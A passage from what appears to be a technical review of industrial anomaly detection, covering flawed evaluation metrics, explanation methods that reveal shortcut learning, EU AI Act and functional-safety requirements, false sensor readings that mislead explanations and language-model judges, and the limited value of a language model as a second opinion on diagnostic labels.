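Point adjustment raises the score of random alarms even more. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 readings are abnormal, in ten faults of 100 readings each, and a program flags 3% of all readings at random. It flags about 30 abnormal readings and raises about 270 false alarms, so its F1 is about 0.05. The chance that at least one alarm falls within a given fault is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Point adjustment counts every reading in such a fault as detected, which raises the number of detected abnormal readings to about 950 and the F1 to about 0.86.

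*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) objects that the rule also ignores delay. In a 48-hour Tennessee Eastman run, the fault lasts 40 hours, or 800 readings. A detector that first flagged the fault at the last reading would get credit for all 800.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests several proposed replacements on 250 time series with one anomaly each, and on five other benchmarks. It scores programs that have no skill, such as ones that output random numbers or regularly spaced spikes, and counts how often they reach 90% of the best score among six real detectors. It also varies the number of attempts from which a dishonest researcher could pick the best.

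| Share of the 250 series on which no-skill programs reach 90% of the best real score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near the anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, based on recall and the false-alarm rate | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, based on precision and recall | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The replacement measures work when researchers make one run and report it. When researchers can report the best of many runs, only the measures based on precision stay reliable, and even these had an exception on one benchmark. Lyu attributes this to base rates. In a typical series only 0.34% of the readings are abnormal, so random alarms have a precision near 0.34% however often someone repeats the attempt. The ROC measures use the false-alarm rate instead, and with only one anomaly per series, a lucky random score can look very good.

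The detector with 118 alarms shows the same difference without any cheating. Its sensitivity of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1% would be an excellent point on an ROC curve, but 85% of its alarms are false.

Some benchmarks also have faulty data. *PaAno* (2026) describes readings labelled as anomalies that nobody could distinguish from normal ones, and datasets in which an anomaly occurs only once or always at the end. Many studies choose the alarm threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data. A plant has to set its threshold before the faults happen, so it should expect a worse result.

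The review *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (October 2026) finds that researchers still have no universally accepted standard for evaluating detectors, and that detectors that do well on one measure often do not do well on others. Published scores are useful for shortlisting detectors, which then need testing on the plant's own data.

### When explanations expose the wrong signal

A bad detector can score well even on a careful test if the test data share a quirk with the training data. Explanations can help because they may show that the detector relies on the quirk.

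Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with two programs that sorted messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. Their method, LIME, removes random words from a message, records how the program's answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to those changes. The words with the largest weights become the explanation.

One program had learned from the original messages of an online discussion archive, and the other from a cleaned version without many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. Ribeiro and colleagues also collected 1,638 web pages about the two subjects as a realistic test.

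| Accuracy | Original program | Cleaned program |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out messages from the archive | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone who judged the programs by the held-out messages alone would have picked the wrong one. The explanations showed that it scored so well because it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people explanations of how each program classified six messages and asked which program would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although they were not machine-learning experts. Other participants marked irrelevant words for removal. After three rounds of this, each with new participants who spent 3.6 minutes on average, the original program generalised much better.

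In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The change was large, although the sample was small and the flaw was easy to see.

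Industrial detectors have such flaws too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a program that inspects photographs of products for defects. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language.) The program compares each photograph pixel by pixel with pictures of defect-free products, and gives it a high anomaly score if even the closest pictures differ a lot. Its F1 score was above 0.9 for five kinds of product.

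Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that detects defects in photographs. They divided its anomaly scores among the pixels and among spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine grain. Most of the score came from the defects, but a considerable part came from fine grain in the background. This suggested that the program would be sensitive to how the photographs were resized. When they switched to a better resizing method, which removes fine grain, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, and F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The original test could not have revealed this weakness because all its photographs had been resized the same way.

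An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found similar effects in many popular detectors. It attributed them mainly to the detectors' structure and less to their training data, so collecting more data may not help.

These explanations were highlighted words and images. Language models can help by summarising many of them. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained programs to recognise five sounds on clips in which one of the sounds always came with another, such as applause with laughter. For each program, they masked short segments of the audio to find those that most affected its answer. Six audio-language models described these segments, and another language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. The researchers kept a concept if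 at least three of the six models supported it.

Four of the five programs had learned to depend on the accompanying sound. The method clearly identified that sound in three cases: laughter, male speech and speaking. In the fourth, it described wind only as a "continuous sound". The fifth program, whose training recordings paired dogs with clocks, had not learned the shortcut, and the method did not report one. The method also made some mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion.

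Bolaños and colleagues found which programs had learned a shortcut by testing them on clips without the accompanying sound. For the program that recognised liquids, recall averaged over target and other clips fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where guessing would give 0.50. The descriptions identified the sound the programs wrongly relied on, and the test measured how much recall fell without it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

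In the wolf experiment, the snow was visible in the pictures and the researchers asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Engineers examining an industrial detector may have no such clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder situation with 200 participants. Some participants received a defective dog-breed classifier that relied on an artificial cue in the images. They rated how strongly they would recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the conditions included a warning about such cues.

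| Median rating of the defective classifier | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the only group that clearly rejected the classifier was the one given both a warning and concept scores. People without a warning who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a median of 3, so their caution did not distinguish a sound classifier from a bad one.

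Adebayo and colleagues also directly compared the pixel maps of sound and defective classifiers. The maps did not reliably show that a classifier relied on a cue such as a hospital tag when the image did not contain that cue. They were poor at showing reliance on a blurred background even when the image had one. They also highlighted the tag for sound classifiers that had learned to ignore it. An engineer using these maps could therefore miss a real flaw or suspect one that does not exist.

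*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues, also writing in 2022, state that their results may not carry over to time series. Bolaños and colleagues experimented with audio, which is closer to sensor data, but they planted the cues themselves and did not test whether people unaware of the cues would recognise the problem.

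The results probably differ from Ribeiro's because the cue in Ribeiro's study was easier to recognise. Almost anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. In a plant, a detector's unexpected dependence on one of 52 sensors may be a flaw or may reflect a real physical connection that the engineer had not considered.

### Grounds to reject, not to certify

Suppose engineers recorded all their training faults during a test campaign, and a spare pump happened to be running throughout. A detector could learn to raise an alarm whenever the spare pump draws current. It would score almost perfectly on held-out data from the same campaign.

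If an explanation layer faithfully reported the pump's current as the main reason for an alarm, any engineer who knew the plant would be suspicious of the detector. The engineer could then run the spare pump while everything else was healthy. If the alarm sounded, the engineer would have good reason to reject the detector without waiting for it to miss a real fault. Explanations are most valuable for verification when they suggest a test that nobody had thought of.

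Testing the detector is better than rejecting it on the explanation alone. Feature attributions can flag healthy sensors because of smearing, and they can also flag cues that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed which of their classifiers were defective by adding the cue being tested to images that lacked it and counting how often the answer changed. Operators can run the same experiment with the spare pump.

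Suppose the engineers read 50 explanations and every one cites sensible flows and pressures. This rules out some flaws and gives a reason to hope that the detector will keep working when conditions change. If two detectors had similar test results, the engineers could reasonably prefer the one with the more sensible explanations. But the explanations don't show how many faults the detector missed, and the engineers can work out the false-alarm rate only if someone finds out which alarms were real.

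In Ribeiro's experiment, explanations helped people pick the better program, but that program was still wrong on 31% of the new web pages. Measuring this error rate required labelled pages, so the explanations alone could not have certified the program.

### Explanation and performance in law and standards

The EU's AI Act treats explanation and accuracy as separate requirements. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and can override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. A well-explained detector with a high miss rate could satisfy much of Articles 13 and 14 but fail Article 15.

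The instructions that Article 13 requires must state the accuracy against which the provider tested the system. An operator should therefore receive performance figures as well as reasons for individual outputs. Article 15 sets no numerical minimum for accuracy, so the appropriate level depends on the use.

None of these three articles applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* places systems used in critical infrastructure under the earlier date. The Act's list covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so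 a detector that only advises a factory's maintenance team may fall outside it.

The functional-safety standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for those in process plants, grade a safety function by how likely it is to fail when it is needed. For functions that rarely have to act, this probability must be below 10% at safety integrity level 1, below 1% at level 2 and below 0.1% at level 3. A detector that misses one fault in ten would fall just short of level 1, even if the sensors and shutdown valve never failed.

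Engineers would need 29 successes in a row to support level 1 with 95% confidence if they only counted trials, 299 for level 2 and 2,995 for level 3. In practice, they also rely on component failure data, regular proof tests and strict control of the development process. Those methods suit valves and relays better than a neural network, whose errors depend on its training data.

Standards bodies are still working out how to fit AI into this framework. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.

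Its planned successor, TS 22440, would set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, states that engineers should use that part with the existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

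CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 that discusses explainability under staff training and oversight, and testing in a separate section. The guidance advises operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions, to help people validate its outputs. It also calls it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for industrial plants, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

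Even their own worked example omits the performance figures. It describes a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The requirements include "reliable predictive failure detection" and rare erroneous alarms that provide context. The success targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The example sets no limit on the share of failures the system may miss and gives no number for how rare the erroneous alarms must be.

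## Explanations of faulty or unfamiliar sensor data

A detector that has passed every test can still raise a false alarm when a sensor gives it a wrong reading. This is the hardest case for an explanation layer because the detector can still calculate correctly, the feature attribution can divide the result exactly among the inputs, and the language model can describe both accurately.

### A correct calculation on a false reading

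Suppose a detector watches a reactor for overheating with the score

s = 1 + 0.5 (T − 80) − 0.2 (F − 50),

where T is the temperature in °C and F is the coolant flow in cubic metres an hour. It raises an alarm when s exceeds 4. The reactor is at its usual 80 °C and the coolant flow is 49, but the thermometer has drifted upward and reads 88. The score is 1 + 4 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the alarm sounds.

For a simple sum like this, the Shapley values are the terms themselves, 4.0 for temperature and 0.2 for flow. A language model could write that the alarm sounded because the reactor had warmed by 8 °C while the coolant flow had dropped slightly, which suggests a loss of cooling. This explanation accurately reflects the detector's decision, and the small drop in flow is real, but the reactor has not warmed. With a correct temperature reading, the score would be 1.2.

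The attribution cannot reveal the error, because a reactor that really was at 88 °C would produce the same score, attribution and text.

A thermometer that drifts low is more dangerous than one that drifts high. If the reactor is at 90 °C and the thermometer reads 82 °C, the score is 2.2 instead of 6.2. No alarm sounds, and a routine summary of the readings would describe a healthy reactor.

Sensor readings can also be correct but out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the detector was built, for example because they come from a new product or a worn tool. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions about ultrasonic welding by querying a monitoring system. In all 54 attempts, three Claude models gave the answer that the system's output implied. But one of the system's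 classifiers, which judges whether the metal surface is clean, polished or contaminated, was right only 57% of the time when the welding tool was in a condition absent from the classifier's training data.

### An experiment with household electricity

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether prose explanations help readers judge a model's output, including output based on false readings. Their model forecasts a household's electricity use one week ahead and raises no alarms. It uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and its inputs are consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The data came from a house near Paris, with 140 weeks used for training and 60 for testing. The forecasts were off by 20.55 kWh on average, and the household used about 177 kWh in a typical week.

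GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned the Shapley values of every forecast into at most six bullet points for a lay reader. Such texts scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. GPT-4o's explanation for one week in November 2009 correctly identified the time of year as the factor that raised the forecast most. It also included advice to "reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25 kWh, but the household used 33 kWh more than forecast.

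The same two language models then acted as judges, instructed to answer as someone with limited knowledge of statistics. They made 2,730 judgements across five tasks. Each row below compares judges given the same figures, with and without the prose.

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with prose for this week or for another week | 45.0% | 47.9% (this week), 45.8% (another week) |
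| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Decide whether a forecast is reliable: normal readings | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Decide whether a forecast is reliable: falsified readings | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that good prose did not make the judges more accurate, but these tasks had little chance of showing a benefit. Judges estimated the error by choosing among four sizes, and the error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks. A judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 48.3% on the first two tasks, more than any group in the table.

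The small drop in accuracy in the first task is also due to how replies were scored. In 95 of the task's 720 judgements, the reply contained no readable confidence rating and was counted as wrong. Such replies were more common with prose. Excluding them, accuracy was 46.7% without prose and 46.5% with it.

### What happened with falsified readings

For the fifth task, Lukassen and colleagues made a second version of each test week with false consumption figures. In the cold season, they replaced the previous week's figure with about 51 kWh, and in the warm season with about 328 kWh. They changed the six earlier weeks in the same direction. Then they reran the forecast, the Shapley values and the prose so that all three matched the false readings.

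The judges correctly flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they did not see the prose and 15% when they did. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 55% to 29% and GPT-4o's from 5% to 1%, so DeepSeek-R1 accounted for nearly all of the measured harm. With the prose, the judges were more confident on average when they wrongly trusted a falsified forecast (3.95 out of 5) than when they flagged one (3.56), so high confidence was not a sign that they were right.

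Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the prose rationalised the strange readings. Their results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that prose makes a judge more likely to call any forecast reliable. In their statistical model, adding prose multiplied the odds of the answer "reliable" by about 3.3 for normal readings and 3.1 for falsified ones. The rise from 95% to 98% and the fall from 30% to 15% may therefore be the same effect. If so, making the prose more accurate would not solve the problem.

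The study's code created the false readings by setting last week's figure 20% below the lowest value on record or 20% above the highest, give or take 5 kWh. A program that compared that figure with the recorded minimum and maximum would have flagged all 60 falsified cases. The judges were instructed to consider whether the inputs looked unusual for the season, but their instructions did not include those limits.

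### Prose about the wrong week

The second task included a placebo test to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation at all. Some judges received the explanation for the week in question, some received one for a different week, and some received none. Average confidence was 3.95 with the right explanation, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.81 with none.

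Judges were significantly more confident when they read prose about the correct week than when they read none. The increase from prose about the wrong week fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the two kinds of prose, so reading about the correct week rather than the wrong one had no measurable benefit.

That does not prove the two are equivalent. Lukassen and colleagues required a 95% probability that the true difference in accuracy lay within a range they defined as too small to matter, but the probability was 43%. They also did not run a placebo test with falsified readings, which would have shown whether the reassurance came from the explanations' content.

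Confidence also rose without prose. In the first task, it averaged 3.33 when judges had only the forecast and its inputs, and 3.81 once they also had the Shapley values and the model's accuracy figures. Adding prose raised the average to 3.92, but this further increase was too small to be significant.

### Which conclusions survive

The judges were two language models, one from 2024 and one from early 2025, and no people took part. The study covers one household, one forecasting model and one crude kind of falsification. The drop from 30% to 15% is therefore not an estimate of what would happen in a control room.

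Language models are not always good substitutes for people in such tests. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) repeated two experiments on AI advice, replacing the human participants with language models. In one of them, the models were so accurate without advice that they had little room to improve. But the pattern in confidence also appears in people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that explanations based on Shapley values raised human analysts' confidence without improving their performance.

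Two conclusions still hold. The reactor example shows, without any experiment, that a faithful explanation of a result gives no protection against false input. And a system that looks harmless on normal data can do harm on faulty data, so engineers need to test it on both. Explanations also failed to flag altered data in another setting. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found that none of 30 explanations of a simulated power-grid controller flagged shifted demand readings, although they tested only one size of shift and did not compare the explanations with a simple detector.

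Newer models still pass on false values. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from their tools. When the tool was an arithmetic program, the models repeated the altered number in 35.5% of cases on average. Some reasoning traces contained the correct value, but the models rarely warned the user.

Instructing a model to check its inputs may help. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced the problem for all three kinds of tool they tested. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) added a similar line to the prompt in a different test, but models detected faults no more often. A plant may be a harder setting than either test, because a model can recalculate a wrong sum but cannot independently check a reactor's temperature.

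Language models can find faults in a result when that is their only task. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models 500 plotted forecasts, half of them distorted, and asked whether each was reasonable. The best model had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. The past data in the plots were always genuine, so the models only had to check the forecast.

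### A warning before the prose

Lukassen and colleagues propose showing operators a separate warning, before the explanation, when the input is unusual. The system could compare each reading with the range that covers most of the training data. They have not tested the idea, but it has a clear advantage over asking the language model to mention anything odd, because the warning would appear whatever the model writes.

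*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) describes two ways to set the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar sensor data. Engineers can choose an acceptable range for each sensor, or estimate how densely the training data cover each region of sensor values and mark where they become sparse. With many sensors, the ranges have to be wide because each added sensor raises the chance of a false warning, as it does with separate alarm limits.

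In the reactor example, suppose the training data contain temperatures from 76 to 84 °C. A range check would flag the false reading of 88 but miss the false reading of 82 when the reactor is actually at 90, because it only detects values outside the range of the training data.

A real temperature of 88 °C would produce the same warning, so the operator still has to find out whether the reactor or the thermometer has changed. An alarm from a detector built only on normal data, such as T², already means that the data are unusual. A separate warning is more useful for a diagnostic model trained on known faults, which may otherwise assign an unfamiliar reading to one of its categories.

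Unfamiliar data may also come from a healthy machine. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated steel-rolling mill, where a new product can change the readings as much as a failing bearing does. Their system detects the change, adapts its anomaly detector to the new data, and plots how each sensor's Shapley values change over time. In one example, the typical Shapley value for a motor current fell below zero when a bearing began to fail, which would prompt an expert to look at the raw signal. The attribution helps here because the expert compares it with earlier ones.

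Some systems attach a reliability label to the detector instead of to the reading. *An Agentic AI Pipeline for Appliance-Level Energy Anomaly Detection and LLM-Driven Recommendations* (2026) describes a household system that labels its microwave detector less reliable and its fridge detector more reliable, based partly on false alarms over 30 days. The language model's stated confidence should match the label. Such labels can influence what a model writes. Yang and colleagues found that marking search results as "Low" reliability made every model they tested repeat fewer false answers. But because the label applies to the detector, readings from a broken fridge sensor would still be labeled more reliable.

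The wording of a warning matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that one way of displaying a language model's uncertainty made people check outside sources less. A control-room warning should therefore name a check, such as comparing the thermometer with a second one. The check should also fit the suspected cause, and Klymenko's division into process, instrument and data-path causes is useful for this.

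### Judging each measurement before using it

A more ambitious approach is to estimate what a sensor should read and correct its reading before the model uses it. It is hard to choose which other sensors to trust for this estimate. Two readings may agree because they measure related things, or because both come from the same faulty instrument. Correlations cannot distinguish these cases, but a plant's documents often can.

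Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, use a language model to read those documents. The method has four steps:

1. Before the system goes into service, the language model writes a description of each variable: where the measurement comes from, what it does in the process, and which other variables could check it independently. A second program turns each description into a list of 128 numbers.
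2. A small numerical model uses these lists to select other variables and calculates a reference value x* from them. It never uses the reading x that it is checking.
3. The system compares x with x* and subtracts the typical disagreement among the other sensors. If many sensors depart from their references together, the plant has probably changed, and the system leaves the readings alone.
4. If the remaining disagreement is larger than 95% of those in clean data, the system moves the reading towards the reference.

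The corrected reading is

(1 − ηa) x + ηa x*,

where η measures how reliable the reference was on clean data and a rises from 0 to 1 as the disagreement becomes rarer. Suppose the other sensors imply a reactor temperature of 80 °C, η is 0.9 and a is 1. The reading of 88 becomes 0.1 × 88 + 0.9 × 80 = 80.8. The detector's score falls from 5.2 to 1.6, and the false alarm disappears.

The language model never receives live readings and does not set thresholds or corrections. This restriction is sensible because *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that language models often failed to use correct sensor data when it was given as numbers and contradicted a user's statement.

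Zong, Jia and He tested the method with eight forecasting models on three processes: the preheating of steel ladles, the thickening of mining waste, and a simulated penicillin fermentation. The method reduced the average error in all 24 combinations of model and process. The mean reduction was 30.7% on ordinary test data and 80.3% on data with injected faults such as drift, constant errors and missing values. In one set of 47 corrupted fermentation cases, the method reduced the error in all but one, which had a constant error in the temperature reading, the same kind of fault as in the reactor example. The method did reduce the effect of temperature errors for the ladles.

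Much of the improvement came from the numerical part. The table gives the average error of two of the forecasting models on corrupted fermentation data.

| Version of the method | Transformer | ModernTCN |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.94 | 3.28 |
| Language model's descriptions assigned to the wrong variables | 1.56 | 2.64 |
| References chosen by correlation | 1.27 | 1.82 |
| Plain variable information instead of the language model's descriptions | 0.99 | 2.09 |
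| Full method | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Plain variable information gave most of the benefit with the Transformer, while the language model's descriptions more than halved the remaining error with ModernTCN. These descriptions are only as accurate as the documents, however, so a transmitter that someone moved without updating the records could become a trusted but wrong reference.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method from the same group that gives the language model a larger role. The language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and summary diagnostics, then judges whether a forecasting model's errors come from a biased sensor or from a change in the process. The system combines this judgement with later measurements to make a limited correction, or keeps the original forecast if the evidence is weak.

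On the thickening process, this reduced errors under hidden process changes by about 20%. Results for faulty sensors were uneven, and two of the seven forecasting models got slightly worse. The language model contributed little. For one forecasting model, the error under hidden changes fell from 22.96 to 18.47 without the language model's judgement, and to 18.33 with it.

Both methods correct forecasts, where a more accurate number is always an improvement, but in an alarm system the same kind of correction could silence a real alarm. If the reactor had a hot spot that only one thermometer could detect, the other sensors would still imply 80 °C, and the correction would change a true reading of 88 °C to 80.8 °C. It would be safer to leave the reading unchanged and show the operator both the measured 88 °C and the implied 80 °C before any explanation of what the reactor is doing.

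## The language model as a second opinion

Explanation layers such as FaultExplainer take the alarm as given. A language model can also judge whether a proposed diagnosis is right, which seems to give the operator a second opinion. Agreement between the two opinions is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right if both tend to be wrong in the same cases, and disagreement is useful only if someone can find out which is right.

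### Two opinions from one thermometer

In the reactor example, the thermometer's reading had drifted to 88 °C while the reactor stayed at 80 °C. A language model given the same reading will probably agree with the detector that the reactor is overheating. Consulting ten language models would not help, because all ten would receive the same false reading.

Two sources can also share errors when every sensor works. Suppose a diagnostic model and a language model are each wrong in 20% of cases, and there are only two possible answers, so that two wrong sources always agree. If both are wrong in a share b of cases, both are right in 0.6 + b, and the chance that an agreed answer is right is

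(0.6 + b) / (0.6 + 2b).

| Both wrong | They agree in | An agreed answer is right in |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of cases (independent errors) | 68% of cases | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

With identical errors, the second opinion always confirms the first and adds no information.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* treats two medical tests as independent evidence only if they rest on different biology, such as visible changes in tissue and a PCR test. In a plant, a second thermometer or a heat balance would be closer to independent evidence than another program reading the first thermometer. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* adds that when two tests depend on each other, the accuracy of the second changes with the result of the first. Engineers therefore have to measure a language model's accuracy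 on cases where the detector raised an alarm, because its accuracy over all cases may be quite different.

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* examined whether such programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* calls the assumption of independence "problematic" and argues that experiments cannot justify it for software that must almost never fail.

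Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

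A language model and a conventional classifier differ much more in how they work than two language models do, so there is some reason to expect them to make different mistakes.

### An agent that accepts or rejects labels

In Lopes and colleagues' oil-well system, the language model (Qwen3.5-397B) compares readings from four sensors with its stored profiles and marks each proposed label VALID or INVALID.

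For example, the profile for an unintended safety valve closure includes rising pressure down the well and falling pressure near the wellhead, because the closed valve separates the two. If the proposed label is a valve closure but both pressures have fallen, the model can cite the mismatch as a physical reason against the label. The model also produces its own ranking of the two most likely events.

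Lopes and colleagues tested the flag on 187 proposed labels, covering seven types of event.

| | Label correct | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| INVALID | 49 | 28 | 77 |
| Total | 149 | 38 | 187 |

The language model marked 110 labels VALID, and 100 of them were correct, which gives the reported precision of 91%. But about 80% of all the labels in the test were correct, so a program that marked every label VALID would have had a precision of 80%. The model marked the other 77 labels INVALID, but 49 of those were correct.

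The INVALID flag can still help an engineer decide which labels to check. The 77 labels marked INVALID include 28 of the 38 wrong ones, whereas 77 labels picked at random would include about 16 wrong ones.

### What the flag adds to a label

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a flag should change someone's confidence. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, define it for medical tests as the probability of a result in patients with the disease, divided by its probability in patients without it. Here correct labels take the place of patients with the disease:

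- VALID: (100/149) / (10/38) = 0.671 / 0.263 ≈ 2.55
- INVALID: (49/149) / (28/38) = 0.329 / 0.737 ≈ 0.45

To use the ratio, an engineer converts the probability p that the label is right into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A label that is 80% likely to be right has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After a VALID answer, the odds are 4 × 2.55 = 10.2, and the probability is 10.2 / 11.2, or about 91%. After an INVALID answer, the odds are about 1.8 and the probability is about 64%.

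| Label right before the flag | After VALID | After INVALID |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 80% | 91% | 64% |
| 95% | 98% | 89% |

INVALID raises the odds that the label is wrong by a factor of 2.2. Parikh and colleagues class a ratio between 2 and 5 as a small increase. A label that had an 80% chance of being right is still more likely right than wrong after the language model rejects it. A rejected label is more likely wrong than right only if its initial chance of being right was below about 69%. For a reasonably good classifier, INVALID is therefore a reason to check the label, but not to replace it.

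The ratios are also uncertain because there are only 38 wrong labels. The 95% interval for VALID runs from about 1.5 to 4.4, so the 91% could be between 86% and 95%. The 64% could be between 57% and 71%.

The average combines very different results for different types of event. For valve closures, which leave a clear pattern, the model accepted 95% of correct labels and rejected 80% of wrong ones. For hydrates (ice-like plugs) in the service line, it rejected 71% of correct labels and 75% of wrong ones. Real cases of this event vary widely, while the profile describes only the typical one, in which all four readings fall. Lopes and colleagues call the model a "skeptic" here and consider this the right way for it to fail, but because it rejects right and wrong labels about equally often, its flag gives an engineer almost no information. These rates are rough, since most types of event had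 only five wrong labels in the test.

The language model also uses the same sensors and data preparation as the models it checks. The gauges down the well often stop reporting when an event begins, and the preparation step fills the gaps, sometimes with zeros, so the language model and the upstream models work from the same filled-in values. In another part of the study, the language model had to recognise events of a type missing from its profiles, and it described many of them as a loss of telemetry.

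### Wrong labels drawn at random

Lopes and colleagues created each of the 38 wrong labels by picking an event at random from the other six types, rather than using mistakes that a classifier had made. The resulting estimate of how well the model rejects errors is more likely to be too high than too low, although they describe it as "conservative".

A classifier tends to confuse events that look alike, such as a hydrate in the service line and one in the production line. A wrong label chosen at random is the closest look-alike only one time in six. Most of the other wrong labels are easier to reject because the sensor pattern contradicts them more plainly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this problem spectrum bias. A test's measured accuracy depends on which patients a study includes, and may not carry over to other patients.

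If the language model accepted half of a real classifier's mistakes instead of 26%, the likelihood ratios would be 1.34 for VALID and 0.66 for INVALID. An 80% chance that a label is correct would then rise only to 84% after VALID and fall to 73% after INVALID.

The correct labels may bias the result in the other direction. They include labels for unusual events that a real classifier would have got wrong. The events a real classifier labels correctly are probably more typical, so the language model might accept more than 67% of those labels. The bias from the wrong labels is probably larger, because look-alike events differ so little in the four readings. Testing the language model on the classifier's actual output would show the net effect, and whether the classifier and language model together do better than the classifier alone.

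### When the language model makes the final choice

Kim made that comparison on the Tennessee Eastman Process. He trained his classifier, a logistic regression, on 300 runs. The 150 separate test runs were split equally among normal operation and Faults 1, 4, 6, 13 and 15.

Each of the seven language models diagnosed every run three times, first from the sensor summary alone, then from the same prompt again, and finally with the classifier's answer added.

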